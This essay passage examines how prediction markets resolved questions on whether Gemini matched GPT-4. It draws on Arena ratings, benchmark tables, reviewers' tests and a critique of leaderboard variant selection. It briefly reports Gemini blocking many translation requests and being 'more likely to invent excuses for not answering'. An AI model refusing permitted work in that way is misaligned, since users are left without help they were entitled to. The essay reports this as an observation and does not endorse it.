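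Web search does not always earn a chatbot more votes, however. In late 2023, LMSYS had added two models from the company Perplexity that had web access, partly to see how much fresh information helped. The larger one, built on Meta's Llama 2, was rated 1080 in December, compared with 1069 for Meta's own Llama 2 chatbot. The Perplexity model had only 1,500 votes, so the 11-point difference could be due to chance.

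Web access probably does not fully explain Bard's lead over plain Gemini Pro. Google's Jeff Dean said Bard was using a new Gemini Pro model with the suffix "scale", but did not explain what that meant. Google had also tuned Bard to give long, analytical answers, while the plain entries sometimes opened with a single sentence or even a single word. Plain Gemini Pro may therefore have ranked lower than its abilities deserved, and Bard higher. Neither rank is a good measure of the underlying model, and the votes cannot separate the effects of search, the new version and the style of the answers.

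The case for accepting the result is that people use products rather than bare models, and they have little reason to care whether a better answer came from the model's memory or from a search. LMSYS's policy supports this view by listing "GPT-4+browsing" next to Bard as an example of a service that could join the leaderboard.

But the January ranking was an unfair comparison of products, because it matched Google's finished product, Bard, against OpenAI's models on their own. The Arena's GPT-4 entries had no web access, while OpenAI's paying customers could use GPT-4 with browsing in ChatGPT. The ranking is good evidence that voters slightly preferred Bard's answers to those of the two older GPT-4 models, but weak evidence that Gemini Pro was the better model.

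### Tests outside the Arena

In December 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested plain Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the open model Mixtral on ten sets of questions and tasks for *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. Every model got the same prompts and one attempt per question, which avoided the mismatched conditions in Google's tables. The researchers turned off Gemini's optional safety filters and published their code.

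| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 65.2 | 67.8 | 80.5 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| Translation, where Gemini Pro answered | 53.3 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
| Translation, all requests | 21.7 | 40.0 | 48.2 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 |

Gemini Pro was slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on most English tasks and far behind GPT-4 Turbo. On multiple-choice questions it chose the last option, D, too often, and it lost track of who was holding what when people in a story swapped objects. It beat both GPT models at sorting words and completing sequences of brackets. In translation it was close to GPT-4 Turbo when it gave an answer, but it blocked many requests.

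These results are consistent with the low Arena ranks of plain Gemini Pro. The newer model in Bard may still have been much better, but it would have had to improve a lot in one month to match GPT-4 without search.

Another early comparison, *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024), favoured Gemini on translating idioms. For "float your boat", Gemini gave the meaning in Chinese, while GPT-4 translated word for word. This was one of only 14 examples, so the test is weak evidence about translation in general.

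Google released Gemini Ultra to the public on 8 February and renamed Bard "Gemini". *Alphabet's Gemini AI rollout reveals the battle lines* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the version with Ultra cost $20 a month, the same as ChatGPT Plus. Google said that outside raters in its own blind tests preferred the new chatbot to leading competitors. An Arena listing would have let outsiders check this claim.

The newsletter Understanding AI spent several days testing Ultra against ChatGPT. Its article *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* found several tasks where ChatGPT was better and none where Gemini clearly was. Gemini answered that a pound of bricks weighs the same as two pounds of feathers. It also failed a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the host opens both other doors and shows a goat behind each, so the player's own door must have the car. ChatGPT got both right. In a proofreading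 test with about a dozen deliberate mistakes, ChatGPT usually caught three to five and Gemini one or two.

Two things may have helped ChatGPT in these tests, though neither explains the proofreading result. The author noted that the riddles had circulated online in early 2023, when GPT-3.5 was failing them, so OpenAI had had a year to train its models on such questions. ChatGPT could also run Python code, which may have helped it with a physics problem that it solved in all four attempts and Gemini never solved.

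Coagulopath also answered "No" to whether Ultra was as good as GPT-4. The blogger found Ultra more easily confused and more likely to invent excuses for not answering, but thought Gemini was better at creative writing, with livelier prose and poems that didn't have to rhyme, and perhaps better at programming. Beebom's *Gemini Ultra vs GPT-4* scored a coding task and a mathematics problem as ties, though its headline said Google still lacked "the secret sauce". Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had tried Ultra before its release, was more positive. In a passage Willison quoted on launch day, Mollick wrote that there were now two advanced models to study instead of only GPT-4.

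These were all small tests, and the reviewers chose their own questions and knew which model they were using. They still agreed that Ultra was in GPT-4's class, and the three who ran detailed comparisons put GPT-4 ahead overall. The clearest exception was creative writing, where judgments are largely a matter of taste.

### Later criticism of the Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) argued that the Arena favoured large companies. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Their main objection was that a company could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see their ratings, and release only the best one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the Arena between January and March 2025.

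Choosing the best of several ratings inflates the result because some of the winner's advantage is luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model on Chatbot Arena. They scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. In a simulation, testing many variants raised the best score by far more, but the paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

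"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reported that the Arena showed some models much more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company whose models appear in more contests receives more user questions that it can train on. In one experiment, adding Arena data to a model's training raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the Arena.

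The Arena's team, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on private testing had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any company could use them. It also said that the ratings of the two identical copies did not really differ, because their margins of error overlapped. LMArena called the simulated gains arbitrary because they depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It added that it deliberately showed the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, was not the Arena.

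The reply on margins of error is correct but does not answer the main objection, since a company would benefit from noise by picking the highest of several ratings. Willison made a similar complaint about the team's first response on Twitter, which did not address companies choosing their best score.

Little of this applies directly to Bard's result in January 2024. Singh and colleagues collected their data on private variants a year later. They suspected the practice was older, but their examples of suspiciously quick changes at the top of the leaderboard date from November 2024 onwards. There is no evidence that Google first tested several versions of Bard privately. Bard also kept its lead over the older GPT-4 models after another 9,000 votes, which would have removed most of the advantage from any lucky start. Unequal sampling matters even less when comparing Google with OpenAI, because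 their models received similar shares of the Arena's data during the study period, 19.2% and 20.4% respectively.

The criticism matters more for August 2024, when the rules allowed private testing. Gemini led GPT-4o by 14 points, and even LMArena's low estimate of the possible gain from private testing is 11 points. If Google had tested dozens of variants, choosing the best one could have produced most of that lead, but nobody has shown that it did.

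## How the markets were resolved and what was disputed

By the end of 2024, a market creator could find evidence for either answer, depending on the test, the version of GPT-4 and the date. Among the markets that compared Gemini directly with GPT-4, only hyperion's text market has a known outcome. In early 2025, hyperion resolved it YES, and a commenter called the decision debatable. The journalist Kevin Roose ran the larger market on whether Google would mostly catch up with OpenAI. He resolved it NO and got more complaints.

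### hyperion's criteria

hyperion asked in the title whether Gemini would "perform better" than GPT-4, but set an easier test in the description. Gemini's results on text only had to be "equal or extremely close across a wide range of benchmarks". hyperion gave MMLU, HumanEval and WinoGrande (a test of common-sense reasoning) as examples, along with chat tests such as MT-Bench. Gemini also had to handle at least 8,000 tokens, or word fragments, at a time, like the smaller version of GPT-4.

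A tie would therefore count as YES, which the title doesn't suggest. The easier test may be left over from hyperion's earlier market, which Accrue's *Markets by hyperion* lists as a question about a competitor "of comparable capability". The Gemini market's description still mentions "the group that develops a competitor", which makes more sense in a question about any company than in one about Google.

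The other conditions concerned evidence and timing:

- Google had to announce its benchmark results publicly or give outside evaluators access through an API.
- If Google released Gemini only as a chatbot and all the benchmarks were Google's own, the market would resolve N/A.
- hyperion would resolve the market as soon as accurate evaluations existed after Gemini's release. It would reach its end date only if outside evaluators had no access to Gemini by the end of 2024.
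- Gemini's opponent would be the GPT-4 API in the month of the evaluation. GPT-4.5 would not count.

hyperion did not specify which Gemini model had to match GPT-4.

### The YES ruling

According to a summary dated 1 February 2025 on the market's Manifold page, hyperion based the YES resolution on a comparison of Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 with GPT-4o. hyperion linked to Google's announcement of the new Gemini model as the source of the benchmarks.

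The model easily met the conditions on access and length. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced on 24 September that developers could use it through Google's API (*Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*). It accepted up to two million tokens, 250 times hyperion's minimum.

The announcement is weak evidence on performance, though. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick reported gains of about 7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and about 20% on two sets of mathematics problems, but these were improvements over earlier Gemini models. Their text contains no score for GPT-4o and no results for the four tests that hyperion had named, and the caption of their benchmark table mentions only Gemini models. hyperion would have needed another source for GPT-4o's scores, and did not cite one.

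GPT-4o probably counts as GPT-4 here, because hyperion wanted the current version and ruled out only GPT-4.5. The same question came up in another Manifold market, *Will an open-source LLM beat or match GPT-4*, where one trader asked "Which GPT-4?" and another asked whether 4o was included. Counting GPT-4o made a YES harder to reach in hyperion's market, since it was OpenAI's highest-rated model on Chatbot Arena that summer.

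The Arena ratings support hyperion's conclusion better than Google's announcement does. In mid-August, a new version of GPT-4o led an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro by 17 points, which implies that GPT-4o would win about 52% of the votes between them. Google built the September model on those experimental versions. YES is a reasonable resolution if "extremely close" is enough, but not if Gemini had to be better.

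The timing is the hardest part to defend. hyperion had promised to rule as soon as accurate evaluations existed, and an earlier ruling could have gone any of three ways:

- **December 2023: NO.** In the Carnegie Mellon tests, Gemini Pro trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 15 points on MMLU and 17 on HumanEval, two of hyperion's own examples.
- **February 2024: N/A.** The public could use Gemini Ultra only as a chatbot, and Fortune (2024) noted that its marginal lead over GPT-4 came from self-reported results. This is close to hyperion's N/A case, although some of Google's cloud customers apparently had API access.
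- **Summer 2024: probably YES.** Programmers had been able to use Gemini 1.5 Pro since April. Its Arena rating before August was 25 points below GPT-4o's, which implies 46% of the votes.

Most traders probably had Google's best model in mind, so hyperion had a good reason not to rule on Gemini Pro. A NO in December 2023 would have felt like a technicality. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives "rulescuck" as slang for a bettor who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality. But that doesn't explain why hyperion waited until 2025, by which time outsiders had been testing Gemini 1.5 Pro for months.

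A commenter on the market page objected to the timing. They thought the first accurate evaluation was closer to Google's launch post of December 2023, but that this didn't matter because the result was the same. Apparently the same person took this back in a follow-up ("Ok, maybe not") after remembering the arguments about CoT@32 and 5-shot. They thought those arguments made the resolution debatable, but had no stake in it.

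December 2023 is a doubtful date for judging Ultra, because hyperion wanted evaluations made after the release and Ultra was not out yet. The MMLU dispute also matters less under hyperion's easier test, which Gemini could pass by being extremely close to GPT-4. The two models were 2.7 or 2.8 points apart with either method. If that counts as extremely close, the answer is YES with both methods. If not, it is NO at 5-shot, where GPT-4 led, and YES with CoT@32, where Gemini led.

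Nobody in the stored comments raised the other problems with the ruling, including the missing GPT-4o scores, and there is no reply from hyperion. Little was at stake, since the most successful trader made only Ṁ266.

### Markets with no known outcome

The outcome and full criteria of "Will Gemini be widely considered better than GPT-4" cannot be found. Opinion in early 2024 favoured a NO, at least for Ultra. Coagulopath, for example, had decided that Ultra was not as good as GPT-4. In *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, Willison (2024) wrote on 8 March that GPT-4 had been the "undisputed champion" only four weeks earlier, just after Ultra's release. He then listed four new models that came near GPT-4 or passed it, and Google's entry was Gemini 1.5.

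The market's resolution criteria could have produced a different answer from the question in its title. If this was the market that JWS and Greenblatt argued about in the Bouchard discussion, it may have depended on the GSM8K benchmark. Google had reported a higher GSM8K score for Gemini Ultra than for GPT-4, so the market could have resolved YES even if most users still preferred GPT-4.

VictorsOtherVector's three Arena markets have no known outcomes either. Accrue's *Markets by VictorsOtherVector* marks them all "Resolved", but no criteria or comments from the creator survive. The markets' high last prices suggest that they resolved YES but don't prove it, because a last price doesn't always reflect a known answer. The same creator's question about publishing a video by the end of January 2024 has a last price of 61%, although the answer must have been obvious by then.

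In the main Arena market, Gemini Ultra had to get a higher rating than "an OpenAI's GPT-4 model" before 1 May 2024. Taken literally, this wording allowed a comparison with any version of GPT-4. In late March, the lowest-rated version was the June 2023 model, at 1158, and the highest was GPT-4 Turbo, at 1251. On the literal reading, a rating of 1159 would have been enough for a YES, although a model with that rating would be expected to win only 37% of the votes against GPT-4 Turbo.

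Ultra does not seem to have received a rating. The creator could have ruled NO, because Ultra had not met the title's requirement, or N/A, because the test never took place. A YES would have meant accepting Bard as a substitute, although Bard ran on Gemini Pro. The last price of 90% is hard to reconcile with a NO, unless traders stopped paying attention well before the deadline. The price should have been close to zero in late April, when Ultra was still unrated.

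The other two Arena markets are easier to judge. In late March, Claude 3 Opus was rated two points above GPT-4 Turbo, which is enough if "higher" means a higher number. Gemini passed two older versions of GPT-4 in January and every version in August, so the market on whether it would do so by the end of 2024 should have resolved YES whichever version its creator meant.

The stored Manifold page for the "Sparks of AGI" market shows no ruling. ShishBasuPalit would have accepted either a paper that tested Gemini on similar tasks, even if it asked for a giraffe instead of a unicorn, or a public comparison with ChatGPT or the GPT-4 API that used the same prompts and no tools or images. A paper would normally take precedence. If Google restricted access permanently, the market would resolve N/A. Unlike hyperion, ShishBasuPalit accepted tests through a chatbot, so Ultra's lack of a general API was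 no obstacle.

Gemini only had to match GPT-4 on half of the tasks, so ties counted in its favour, even when both models failed. Coagulopath's first seven questions, which did not come from the Microsoft paper, show how much this can matter. GPT-4 won four and the other three were ties, two of them because both models failed. Ultra would have scored three out of seven without winning any, one short of a YES.

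### Four readings of the same evidence

The table applies four possible definitions of winning to the evidence at three dates. The verdicts come from an analysis of published figures, not from market creators' resolutions.

| Gemini wins if it has | December 2023 | January 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A higher MMLU score at 5-shot | No | No (same scores) | Unclear: no matched scores found for the newer models |
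| A higher MMLU score with CoT@32 | Yes | Yes (same scores) | Unclear: no matched scores found for the newer models |
| A higher Arena rating than any one GPT-4 version | Unclear: no rating found | Yes | Yes |
| A higher Arena rating than the best GPT-4 version | Unclear: no rating found | No | Yes from 1 August, no by 14 August |

The MMLU rows cover Gemini Ultra, while the Arena rows cover Bard in January and Gemini 1.5 Pro in August. The Arena rows therefore couldn't be used to resolve a market about Ultra alone.

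The two Arena rows for January differ because Bard had passed the older GPT-4 models but not GPT-4 Turbo. LMSYS congratulated Google on "surpassing GPT-4" without naming a version, in an announcement that Analytics India Magazine reproduced. A creator who relied on that announcement could have resolved the market YES without noticing that the best GPT-4 model was still ahead.

On 14 August, a new version of GPT-4o replaced Gemini at the top of the chatbot leaderboard with a rating of 1314, according to OODA Loop, one day after Google had mentioned its lead in a keynote. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* reported that OpenAI had tested the new version for a week under the name "anonymous-chatbot", with over 11,000 votes. After that, Gemini was still ahead only if GPT-4o doesn't count as GPT-4.

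### Kevin Roose's market

Roose co-hosts the podcast *Hard Fork* and based his market on a prediction by his co-host, Casey Newton. The market would resolve YES only if Google's best language model was roughly equivalent to OpenAI's best public model on 31 December 2024 and Google's AI products had "cut into" ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market.

Traders asked early on what the criteria meant. In the comments on an earlier copy of the Manifold page, one asked whether Google needed 20%, 80% or 100% of ChatGPT's users. Another asked whether AI features in email and spreadsheets counted, and whether winning 43% of Arena votes against the best GPT model was roughly equivalent. The stored copies contain no answers from Roose before the end of the year. According to a later copy, one trader sold a position in late 2024 because the criteria were too vague.

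By the end, 807 traders had taken part. Roose resolved the market NO because Google had met only one of the two conditions. Gemini-Exp-1206, an experimental model, ranked first on Chatbot Arena, but Roose did not think Google had taken an appreciable share from ChatGPT. He refused to count the AI summaries in Google's search results.

Traders objected to both parts of this reasoning on the final Manifold page. One pointed out that Gemini had over 50 million downloads on Google's Play Store and ChatGPT over 100 million, and asked Roose to change the ruling to YES. Another disagreed strongly with the NO but accepted it. On the other side, a trader argued that OpenAI's o1 was better than anything from Google, so the first condition had failed too. Someone else complained about "800 bettors and a completely inactive creator on a subjective market".

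Download counts are weak evidence that Google had taken users from ChatGPT, because they show how many people installed each app, not whether ChatGPT's share had fallen. Another trader wrote that Gemini's market share had dropped from 17% to 13% over the year. The trader gave no source, but if the figures are right, they support Roose's ruling.

As in hyperion's market, the title and description did not match. Roose's title was about whether Google would "neutralize ChatGPT's lead", which sounds like catching up, while the description only required cutting into ChatGPT's share. One trader used the title to argue for the stricter meaning, but sold after another replied that only the description mattered and that Roose would have to decide how large a cut was enough.

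### How other platforms handled the same problems

Accrue's *Will Google have the best LLM before 2024?* reproduces a 2023 rule from Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, for models that Chatbot Arena had not yet ranked. Google needed a publicly available model at the top of the leaderboard by 31 December 2023. If a promising model was out but still unranked, Polymarket could wait until 1 February 2024 and then calculate its rating with the Arena's own script.

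This rule would have ended the wait for Ultra quickly, because the public could not use Ultra in 2023. Bard rose to second place within the extra month, but that was not enough. The script would not have settled every case, because it calculates ratings from votes and cannot rate a model that nobody has voted on.

Kalshi, a real-money exchange in the United States, had to explain its rules on ties while its 2024 market was open. Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* quotes the clarification of 14 March 2024 that Kalshi would use the leaderboard's rank column, not the ratings. Models can share a rank when their ratings are too close to separate, and two versions of GPT-4 were sharing first place with Claude 3 Opus at the time. A tie between two OpenAI models would still be a win for OpenAI, but a tie between OpenAI and Anthropic would resolve NO for both.

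By that rule, a two-point lead like Claude's in late March could count as a tie, although it would be a win in a market about ratings. The Manifold market's creator copied most of Kalshi's rules but chose to give tied companies 50% each. When a trader pointed out that this contradicted Kalshi's text, the creator confirmed the 50% rule.

Other questions about 2025 handled ties differently. In Manifold's *What organization will top the LLM*, tied companies would be joint winners. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) used the higher Arena score to break a tie in rank, followed by the number of votes. Polymarket went by score and broke exact ties by alphabetical order, as in Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?*. The same leaderboard could therefore produce several results:

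| Question | Result if Google and OpenAI share first place |
|---|---|
| Kalshi, 2024 | NO for both |
| Manifold market based on Kalshi's rules | 50% each |
| Manifold market with joint winners | Both win |
| Good Judgment Open | The higher score wins, then the larger number of votes |
| Polymarket, 2025 | The higher score wins; if the scores are equal, Google wins by alphabetical order |

Polymarket also had to choose between two versions of the leaderboard, because the Arena had introduced style control, an optional correction for answer length and formatting. Polymarket turned it off for the December question and on for Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* The setting could change the winner, since style control had moved a Gemini model out of first place in November 2024.

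Even a detailed rule can depend on a website that changes. In May 2025, Good Judgment Open had to add a note to its question specifying the "Text Arena" leaderboard because the Arena had a new layout. The question closed in November with Google as the answer.

Some questions ended without a yes-or-no ruling. In Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?*, the creator named the exact GPT-4 version but required a win on "at least X" benchmarks, planning to fill in the number later. The market resolved N/A. Metaculus, a forecasting site, annulled *Will a Gemini model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025) after 81 forecasters had taken part, and gave no reason on the question page.
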